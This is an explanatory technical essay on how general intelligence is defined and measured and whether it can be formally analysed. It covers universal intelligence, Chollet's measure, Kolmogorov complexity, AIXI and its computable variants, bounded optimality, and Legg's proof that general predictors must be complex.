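# How complex a general intelligence must be, and whether it can be formally analysed

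## What do "general intelligence", "complex" and "formal analysis" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can deal with a very wide range of problems, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. No one can test such a machine on everything it might meet. For some smaller systems, engineers have stronger assurance than testing provides, because they describe exactly what a program does, write down exactly what it should do, and prove mathematically that it always does what it should. Whether people could do the same for an AGI depends partly on how complex an AGI has to be. Such a proof might be possible for a short program built around a single idea, but not for a network of billions of numbers that no person chose.

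At its most concrete, the question is whether anyone could prove something useful about a generally intelligent system, such as that it will never copy itself to another computer. But researchers disagree about what counts as general intelligence, and "complex" and "prove" each have several meanings.

### Five kinds of definition

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *General intelligence* illustrates the concept by comparing humans with other animals. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers are born able to build dams, while humans learn to build both, along with much else for which they have no instinct. The entry distinguishes this ability from human-level performance, since a machine might learn across very many fields and still be worse than a person in each. It also distinguishes it from unlimited ability. If someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a code computed from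 the string that nobody can practically reverse, only an agent that already has the string can name it. No agent can therefore succeed at every task, so a definition of general intelligence has to select tasks or weight them.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the selection as wide as they could. In their model an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

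$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can calculate (including the odds of any random events) and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each additional bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score is also at most 1.

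Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can average equally over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weighting produces some odd-looking results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine is useless at anything else. It ranks below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

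Critics have questioned both the measure's practicality and its weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that a computer can only approach the value of $\Upsilon$ in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because nearly all of the score comes from environments with very short descriptions, so an agent could excel at everything in human life and score little higher for it. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

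Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the single absolute scale and also the practice of measuring skill. A developer can buy any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and its experience into new skill, over a stated scope of tasks. The measure gives more credit for tasks where practice is a poor guide to the test, and it makes that idea exact with description lengths:

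$$GD = \frac{K(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{K(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations, and Sol is the shortest program that does well enough in the test situations. The numerator is the number of bits needed to produce Sol given TrainSol. The generalisation difficulty $GD$ is zero if TrainSol also passes the test, and close to 1 if TrainSol is no help in producing Sol.

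Chollet is interested in the scope of human intelligence, which he thinks is narrower than people suppose. For example, people easily find a nearly shortest tour through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which presents the benchmarks that grew out of this work, sets a threshold on the scale by defining an AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

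Chollet's formalism separates the learner from the skill it produces, a distinction that the other definitions tend to blur. His "intelligent system" produces "skill programs", as a training algorithm produces a finished network that plays one game. The learning rule is the program that turns experience into skill, before it has learned anything. The trained system is the learning rule together with everything it has learned. Chollet's measure applies to the learner, and he treats the finished network's skill only as the learner's output.

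*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It uses tests from human psychology and follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on the correlations among people's test scores. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the score: mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing, speed, and three kinds of memory (holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later). As of October 2025, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025), the latest model tested, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

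That zero is the subject of the main technical criticism. In a plain average, strength in one ability makes up for the complete absence of another, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers wrong for a measure of generality. Fourati replaces the plain average with a family of averages,

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the $s_i$ are the $n$ ability scores. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and lower values of $p$ penalise imbalance more heavily. Averaged over $p$ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 drops from 58% (the total Fourati works from) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The direction of the change is convincing, the exact numbers less so. A true zero would wipe out the stricter averages altogether, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that choice; with a floor of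 a trillionth it would be about 4%.

The economic definition is the best known outside research. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI has a smaller place in the company's new principles, issued in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). ARC Prize accepts that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but denies that it measures intelligence because, as Chollet argues, developers can produce task-specific skill with enough data. How a system acquired its skill may not matter much to an employer, or to a regulator worried about jobs.

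A fifth kind of definition appears mostly in theoretical work. It specifies a set of goals and a maximum failure rate, and an agent qualifies if it stays within that rate on every goal. Some versions compare the agent with the best possible agent, so that it isn't penalised for failing at impossible goals. Chollet similarly sets a "sufficient skill threshold" for each task, above which a program counts as having solved it. Because the limit applies to each goal separately, the definition sets a worst-case standard. An average-case standard instead uses a weighted average of performance across tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 goals and the permitted failure rate is 1%. An agent that always succeeds at 990 of them and always fails at the other ten has an average failure rate of exactly 1%, but it doesn't meet the worst-case standard because it exceeds the permitted rate on those ten goals.

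In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a usable definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that every prominent definition fails at least one of these tests. They call the definitions of Hendrycks and Chollet inconsistent because both take human ability as the model of generality, though human ability is specialised. They note that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They call the universal measure infeasible, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that no algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They call the charter's definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

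These charges differ in strength. As Chollet points out, the No Free Lunch theorem concerns an average in which every problem has equal weight. The universal measure does not weight problems equally. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. This is a good argument against demanding strong performance everywhere, but $\Upsilon$ does not demand that, because it is a scale with no pass mark. The charge of inconsistency is largely about the word "general", which one could drop while keeping the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk raised a different objection, that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these. Both claims can be true, because only the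 second assumes limited resources.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that definitions of general intelligence measure different quantities, rather than roughly estimating the same one. The paper applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definition because evidence that machines had replaced workers was lacking. These verdicts may not last, since they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025 and on one person's scoring. The disagreement among them is easier to believe, because each definition leaves much to the reader's judgement.

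| Definition | Does built-in knowledge count? | Are resources bounded? | Average or worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal measure (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, whatever its origin | No charge for time or memory | Average, weighted towards simple environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | No, the measure corrects for it | Experience is charged for, computing time is not | Aggregate over a chosen scope, with chosen task values |
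| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, one ability is general knowledge | Speed is one ability; hardware and energy are open | Average for partial scores; 100% requires every test |
| Economic (OpenAI) | Yes | Not stated | "Most" work, with no rule for counting it |
| Many goals, bounded failure | Usually yes | Not stated | Worst case over the chosen goals |

### Four measures of complexity

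Description length is the most exact measure of complexity and applies to any object that someone can write as a string of bits. For a string $x$,

$$K(x) := \min_{p} \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

where $p$ ranges over programs, $l(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny $K$, because a short loop prints it. For a typical string of a trillion coin flips there is no program much shorter than the string itself.

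The value of $K$ depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. A program written for another machine can run on $\mathcal{U}$ if it is preceded by an interpreter, a program that makes $\mathcal{U}$ imitate that machine. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the string. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2018) quotes Kolmogorov's estimate that reasonable choices of machine would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively fixed.

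A few hundred bits are negligible next to the length of a novel, but they matter a great deal in the formula for universal intelligence because $K$ is in an exponent. A shift of 300 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. One could pick a reference machine whose one-bit program is the game of chess. Chess would then carry half of the greatest possible total weight, and Deep Blue would outrank any agent hopeless at chess. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* showed that the measure is unbiased only under some constraint on the machine.

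No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, then for any number $n$, a second program could use it to find and print the first number whose description length is at least $2n$. This second program needs only $n$ and some fixed code, at most $n + c$ bits in all. It would therefore print, from at most $n + c$ bits, a number that needs at least $2n$ bits, which is impossible once $n$ exceeds $c$. Any program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, but Kolmogorov proved that no computable procedure gives correct lower bounds that grow without limit. In practice, a person can show that an object is simple by writing a short program for it, but has no general method for showing that an object is complex.

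A program's running time is separate from its description length. A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of pi, so this random-looking output has a description length of perhaps a few thousand bits. The simplest such programs take a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of digits, here about $10^{24}$, which would take some thirty million years at a billion steps a second. Much faster methods exist but need somewhat longer code. A table of a trillion coin flips has no description much shorter than itself, yet a machine running at the same speed could read it out in under twenty minutes.

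The two examples differ again in learned information, the amount that a system has taken in from experience. The pi program has learned nothing. The table, if someone recorded it from real coins, consists of almost nothing else. Conditional complexity gives one way to make this exact: Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff write $K(y \mid z)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when $z$ comes free of charge. With the trained system as $y$ and the learning rule as $z$, the result is roughly the information that training added. It also follows that

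$$K(\text{trained system}) \le K(\text{learning rule}) + K(\text{experience}) + c$$

because running the rule on the experience is itself a way of producing the trained system (the experience has to include any random choices made on the way). The size of the file on disk can mislead here. A program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself may end up with gigabytes of numbers, all of which follow from the rules of the game, the learning rule and the starting value of a random number generator. Its description length is small. No person could read the gigabytes any more easily for that.

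The number of distinct mechanisms is often what people mean when they call a mind or a machine complex, and it is the least exact of the four. The pi program and the coin table have about one mechanism each. There is no agreed way to count the mechanisms in a trained network, and test scores do not settle how many there are. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the fact that scores on different tests rise and fall together. Researchers have long disputed whether one underlying capacity causes this, since overlap among many small processes would produce the same correlations. Chollet gives an analogy from sport, where people who run well also tend to swim and throw well, although no one thinks fitness is a single organ.

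Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, a single statistical factor accounted for 90% of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. Later models also tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations regardless of how the models work internally.

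### What a proof could be about

Formal analysis means proving mathematically that a system has some property, starting from an exact description of the system and an exact statement of the property, called a specification. Legg and Hutter describe a coin game simple enough to show each of these parts. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. One agent always guesses one head. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The agent therefore earns 50 cents a round on average. Past tosses carry no information about the next one, so no other agent can do better, which completes the proof that this agent is optimal.

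Most proofs about general intelligence in the literature concern idealised agents. For example, Legg and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. The theorem covers a huge class of environments, but nobody can run AIXI. Formal verification instead checks one particular program or network against a written specification, usually by machine. Verifying a property of a network establishes it only for the weights that were checked, so the network has to be checked again after further training.

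Theorems about a learning rule that a computer can actually run lie between the two. They apply to every trained system that the rule produces, but they typically establish something about learning, such as that errors become rare as experience grows. This does not imply that a given network, after the training it actually had, will avoid a given action. The line between rule and trained system can also shift, because a trained network may itself learn from what it reads while in use, and it then serves as the learning rule for whatever it learns next. Chollet allows for this by letting his skill programs adapt within a task, and he describes the frozen program as a conceptual device because real use involves the whole system as it continues to learn.

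Every proof also depends on its description of the agent's surroundings. If each coin in the game lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. The agent that always guesses one head then earns 18 cents a round on average, when guessing two heads would earn 81. The proof that this agent is optimal is still valid, but it assumes fair coins.

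## Can general intelligence be written as a short program?

The proof about the coin game worked because the player knew the odds beforehand, but a generally intelligent agent has to work out the rules of its surroundings from experience. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a universal method for doing this. Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting, and set out both theories in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Each theory can be written in a line or two of mathematics, so together they are the best evidence that general intelligence could be simple.

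### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. It treats every program for a fixed universal computer $U$ as a possible explanation of the data. A program $p$ of $l(p)$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-l(p)}$, so short programs count for more, as simple environments do in the universal measure. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out. The total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$ is

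$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

and the predicted probability that the symbol $b$ comes next is $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One has 10 bits and alternates forever, so its next symbol is 0. The other has 15 bits and prints 01 three times followed by an endless run of 1s. The first is 5 bits shorter, so it has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight of the second, and the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, it rules out the shorter program and leaves all the weight on the longer one.

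The method learns quickly in terms of data. If the shortest program for a sequence has $K$ bits, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$$

where $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the method gave to the symbol that actually came. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the sum is at most 347. Every occasion on which the right symbol got less than an even chance adds more than a quarter to the sum, so there can be at most 1,386 such occasions, however long the sequence runs. A similar limit holds for sequences with a random element, provided that a program can calculate the odds.

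AIXI adds the choice of actions. At step $k$, after a history of actions $a$ and percepts $e$ (each percept consists of an observation and a reward $r$), it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-l(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment. The last sum is the total weight of the environments that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, including those the agent has already received. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the final step $m$. Further left, the formula alternates between averaging over possible percepts and choosing the best action, because the agent will see each percept before it acts again. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, waits for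 the next percept and repeats the whole calculation.

Nothing in the formula concerns vision, language or any other particular ability. Apart from the format of actions and percepts, a designer chooses only the reference machine $U$ and how far ahead the agent looks. But AIXI is a short definition, not a short program, because no computer can evaluate it exactly. Adding up the weights exactly requires knowing which programs will go on to print the data. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print more, and Turing's work on the halting problem rules out a general method of telling whether it will. A computer can approach $\xi(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how much is still missing. AIXI also has to compare actions, and the ranking of two actions with nearly equal estimates may reverse at any stage.

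The definition can be short because it is based on how much data an agent needs, not how much computing time. Hutter gives the example of an agent that has to decrypt messages when it knows only the public key. The decryption method has a short description, since anyone can in principle recover the secret prime factors from the key, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it. But finding the factors could take any real computer an impossibly long time.

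### The price in running time

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, applies the same weighting to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If a program of $l$ bits would solve the problem in $t$ steps, the search finds the answer within roughly $2^l \cdot t$ steps. The search procedure is a short program and is the same for every problem.

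An action in an unknown environment is harder to check, because its rewards may come much later. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, replaces the check with a proof. It considers programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose each action. Every program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. If AIXI*tl* chose actions by these estimates alone, it would follow a program that always printed the highest possible number. Before acting, it generates every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward. It discards programs without such a proof. At each step it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

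Hutter proved that no program of length at most $l$, running for at most $t$ per step and with a validity proof of length at most $l_P$, can justify a higher estimate of its future reward than AIXI*tl* does. AIXI*tl* needs computation time of order $2^l \cdot t$ per step, after a set-up of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Its own length grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$, because all of its code except those three numbers is fixed.

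AIXI*tl*'s code is short only because it uses running time in place of knowledge or specialised methods. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, the space of 125 characters of text, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, candidate programs of that length. A computer that did $10^{18}$ steps a second and spent one step on each candidate would need about $10^{283}$ seconds, whereas the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. The set-up takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If the limit on proof length, $l_P$, is 10,000 bits, the set-up takes around $10^{3018}$ steps. Doubling $l$ to 2,000 bits makes AIXI*tl* about one bit longer and multiplies the running time of every step by another $10^{301}$.

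Hutter also found a way to avoid the factor $2^l$, but it requires an even larger fixed amount of computation at the start. The guarantee has limitations unrelated to speed, too. A program may act well but have no proof short enough for AIXI*tl* to find, in which case AIXI*tl* rejects it. Since the selected program can change at every step, each program must be able to continue what another began, which is difficult in the middle of a chess game.

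*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes the first approximation to AIXI that a computer could feasibly run, an agent that trades generality for speed. Instead of summing over all programs, the agent uses context tree weighting, which combines models that predict from a limited stretch of recent history. Instead of calculating over all possible futures, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Without being given the rules, the agent learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Its game-playing is long out of date, but it showed that the theory could guide the design of a working program. The agent's class of models limits what it can learn. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*,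 notes that context tree weighting can learn some complex sequences but not others, and proves that more powerful computable predictors must themselves be more complex.

Hutter separates theory from practice in a similar way. Many AI researchers think of intelligence as a large collection of methods and explicit knowledge. He disagrees in theory, because AIXI is simple and "seems to serve all needs", but in practice he would add special-purpose algorithms, probably many of them, to reduce the computation. He also considers the possibility that short programs are useless as a route to intelligence. Evolution may have used its enormous computing power to find information that is now in human genes and guides human reasoning, and a short program that started without this information might take far too long to find it.

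### What the proofs establish about AIXI

Because AIXI has an exact definition, mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Early theorems showed that it has the top score on the universal measure $\Upsilon$ and that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that these results are much weaker than they seem, because the top score depends on the choice of reference machine and every agent is Pareto optimal.

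The main construction in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" starts from any computable policy, even one that always does nothing. It defines a trap, which is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. The construction then uses a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program, so AIXI begins with a strong belief in the trap. Following the policy never produces evidence against this belief, because the trap looks the same as a normal environment until the agent departs. Suppose the belief is about 99% and total reward lies between 0 and 1. AIXI then expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

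With some choices of machine, AIXI predicts only every third bit correctly in a task that rewards each correct prediction, so random guessing would beat it. Some choices also let an agent that does nothing score very close to the maximum on the measure $\Upsilon$. Pareto optimality does not distinguish between agents, because every agent has it. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes the alternatives. AIXI still provably converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but this theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent can converge to optimal performance in all of them.

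Solomonoff induction recovers from a bad choice of machine because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually outweigh a bad starting point. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting point can keep it from trying the actions that would correct it. Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to this lack of exploration. A modified agent called BayesExp explores more, and its average performance converges to the optimum whatever the machine. However, an agent can satisfy this guarantee by entering a trap where rewards are permanently low and then behaving optimally there. BayesExp also has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

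None of this proves that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary reference machine, but there is no principled account of which machines are ordinary. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines can imitate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Without such an account, any proof that AIXI is optimal holds only relative to a chosen machine.

AIXI's description of its surroundings also leaves out the agent itself. AIXI is defined as if it stood outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and nothing in the game could alter how it chooses. A real computer is part of the world, and events there can damage or reprogram it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct fix, joint AIXI, which treats the agent's actions and percepts as one sequence and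 applies Solomonoff's weighting to all of it.

Researchers had generally assumed that this repair fails, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that in one sense it does. They used one of the simplest possible environments, in which the reward is 1 if the agent outputs a 1 and 0 if it outputs a 0. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, though a person would see it almost at once. The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because no program can generate such a sequence and joint AIXI may never choose one. The predictions also do settle in every deterministic environment if the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1. Whether something similar holds for environments with a random element is an open problem.

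*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason to doubt joint AIXI. Joint AIXI's behaviour is probably too hard to compute to be among the hypotheses it considers, so it may be unable to represent its own part in the history correctly. Reflective AIXI avoids this by giving the agent and its possible environments access to the same oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what machines with access to it will do. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a computer can approach the oracle's answers in the limit. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so the theorems about it do not show how an agent with finite resources would treat changes to its own program.

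### Does simplicity depend on the language?

*How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) makes a more radical objection to theories of this kind. Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of a description's form, while the ability to generalise is a property of what a system does. How the two are related depends on what interprets the description. Hardware interprets software and, in his account, physics interprets hardware. He argues that under a suitable interpretation all policies can take equally simple forms, so preferring simple ones should not help a learner. He instead favours choosing the weakest constraint that fits the data, and reports experiments in which this generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate achieved by choosing the simplest.

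The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change the length of the shortest program. If two languages can each imitate the other with a 300-bit interpreter, an object that needs a million bits in one still needs at least 999,700 in the other. Every language also has fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so it can make a finite set of policies equally short, but not infinitely many. AIXI*tl* is therefore short in any ordinary programming language, and changing the language will not give a typical string of a trillion coin flips a short program.

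Bennett's objection does more to weaken the inference that a short program will be good at learning. In prediction, the effect is still bounded, since an additional 300 bits of description causes a one-time increase of about 104 in the limit on Solomonoff induction's total squared error. No such theorem is known for agents, and the trap construction shows that a small difference between machines can make an agent fail. On the bad machine that gives the trap a 99% weight, an interpreter for the original machine takes at most 7 bits. Bennett accepts that simple descriptions tend to generalise in practice. He argues that this happens because physical systems can use only finitely many forms, and processes such as natural selection give the weak constraints simple forms.

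### The best program for a given machine

Engineers usually face the opposite of AIXI*tl*'s situation. They have a particular computer, and the program can be as long as its memory allows but has to act in time. As an essay published by Edge points out, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose bounded optimality as a standard for this situation. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

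$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $l$ now stands for a whole program, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average value of what happens when $M$ runs the program. The time the program spends computing is part of what happens. A chess program that finds perfect moves but loses on the clock gets a low value.

Some program always meets this standard, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. That program is hard to find, because a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. The definition is as brief as AIXI's, but it gives no reason to expect the program it picks out to be short. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

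Researchers have found provably optimal programs in a much smaller setting, a model of a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. The machine has a stock of rules, which could be neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a known running time and average quality, and slower rules are more accurate. If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the most accurate rule that finishes in time. If the arrival time is uncertain, the best program may be a sequence of rules, with the machine acting on the best answer it has when the next letter arrives.

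In one example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The most accurate rule, run alone, finishes in time 30% of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives the best possible expected value, 0.25. In a simulated mail sorter handling about six letters a minute, the best sequence beat the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware.

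Russell and Subramanian extended the analysis to rules that the machine learns from examples. If each learned rule is probably within 0.01 of the best of its kind, and the machine's estimate of that rule's quality is probably within 0.005 of the truth, then the resulting program probably falls short of the optimum by no more than 0.02. This guarantee applies to a learning system that a computer can run, but only for kinds of rule with known limits on learning error. They also relaxed the standard, counting a program as optimal if a machine faster by some constant factor would make up the difference. In the sorting simulation, a single program on a machine four times as fast outperformed the best program for each pattern of arrivals.

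All these proofs treat the rules as black boxes and assume that earlier decisions do not affect later letters. But a general agent's actions change the situations it meets later, and most of what one would want to know about the agent depends on how its rules work internally. Even for chess on the 8-megabyte computer, Russell and Subramanian could say only that a best program exists.

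## Must a computable general predictor be complex?

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and context tree weighting learns only some kinds of pattern. In 2006 Legg proved that no short program that a computer could run, even in principle, can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. What this means for general intelligence depends mostly on which sequences short programs fail to learn.

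### A sequence for every predictor

A sequence here is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can print. A predictor reads the symbols so far and outputs its guess for the next one, and it has to give an answer whatever it reads. In Legg's definition, a predictor $p$ learns to predict the sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if there is a number $m$ such that

$$p(x_1 \ldots x_n) = x_{n+1} \quad \text{for all } n \ge m$$

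The predictor may make any finite number of mistakes, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. It also has unlimited time and memory. Because these requirements are so weak, a proof that a predictor fails to meet them is a strong result.

Predicting one given sequence is easy. If a program prints the sequence, a predictor can count the symbols it has read, run the program one symbol further and output the result. This adds only a few lines of code, so the predictor need not be much longer than the program.

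No predictor, however, can learn every sequence. For any predictor $p$, we can construct a sequence that $p$ gets wrong at every step by making each symbol the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the symbols before it. For example, if $p$ predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, then it first predicts 0, so the first symbol is 1. Now 1 is more common, so $p$ predicts 1 and the second symbol is 0. That restores the tie, and the pattern repeats to give 101010... A slightly better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same construction produces a different sequence that the better predictor always gets wrong.

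The program that prints such a sequence consists of the predictor and some code that runs it and flips its answers. If $\omega_p$ is the sequence for the predictor $p$, then

$$K(\omega_p) \le K(p) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code and is the same for every predictor. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence.

A predictor that gives probabilities instead of definite guesses has the same problem. The program that prints the sequence can calculate the probabilities and always print the less likely symbol, and the predictor then does no better than tossing a coin. The forum post *A math problem I’m trying to figure out now* considers multiplicative weights, a method that draws at random from a pool of strategies and gradually favours those that have done well, so that its expected result comes close to that of the best strategy in the pool. But if the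 pool contains every randomised strategy whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, the combined strategy can compete with them all only because it is not itself of that kind.

### How long a general predictor has to be

The lower bound on complexity now takes only a few lines. Let $C_n$ be the set of sequences with a description length of at most $n$ bits, and let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn all of them. Take any predictor $p$ in $P_n$. It does not learn $\omega_p$, so $\omega_p$ cannot be in $C_n$, which means that $K(\omega_p) > n$. Since $K(\omega_p)$ is at most $K(p) + c$, it follows that

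$$K(p) > n - c$$

This is Legg's Theorem 4.3. It sets a worst-case standard, because a predictor that fails to learn even one sequence in $C_n$ does not qualify.

Legg also showed that about $n$ bits are enough. Suppose there are 1,000 programs of at most $n$ bits, and exactly 600 of them print symbols forever. After reading $k$ symbols, a predictor with the number 600 built in runs all 1,000 programs side by side until 600 of them have printed $k+1$ symbols. It picks the first of these, in some fixed order, whose output agrees with what it has read, and predicts that program's next symbol. At first, the 600 may include some of the 400 programs that eventually stop printing. But each of those 400 prints only finitely many symbols, so once $k$ is large enough, only the 600 that print forever can qualify. From then on, every program that prints the wrong sequence is ruled out at its first mismatch,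 and the predictor eventually makes no more errors.

The method needs exactly the right number. With 601 built in, the predictor would at some point wait forever for one more program, while with 599 it might stop waiting just before the slowest program finished at every step, and so never learn that program's sequence.

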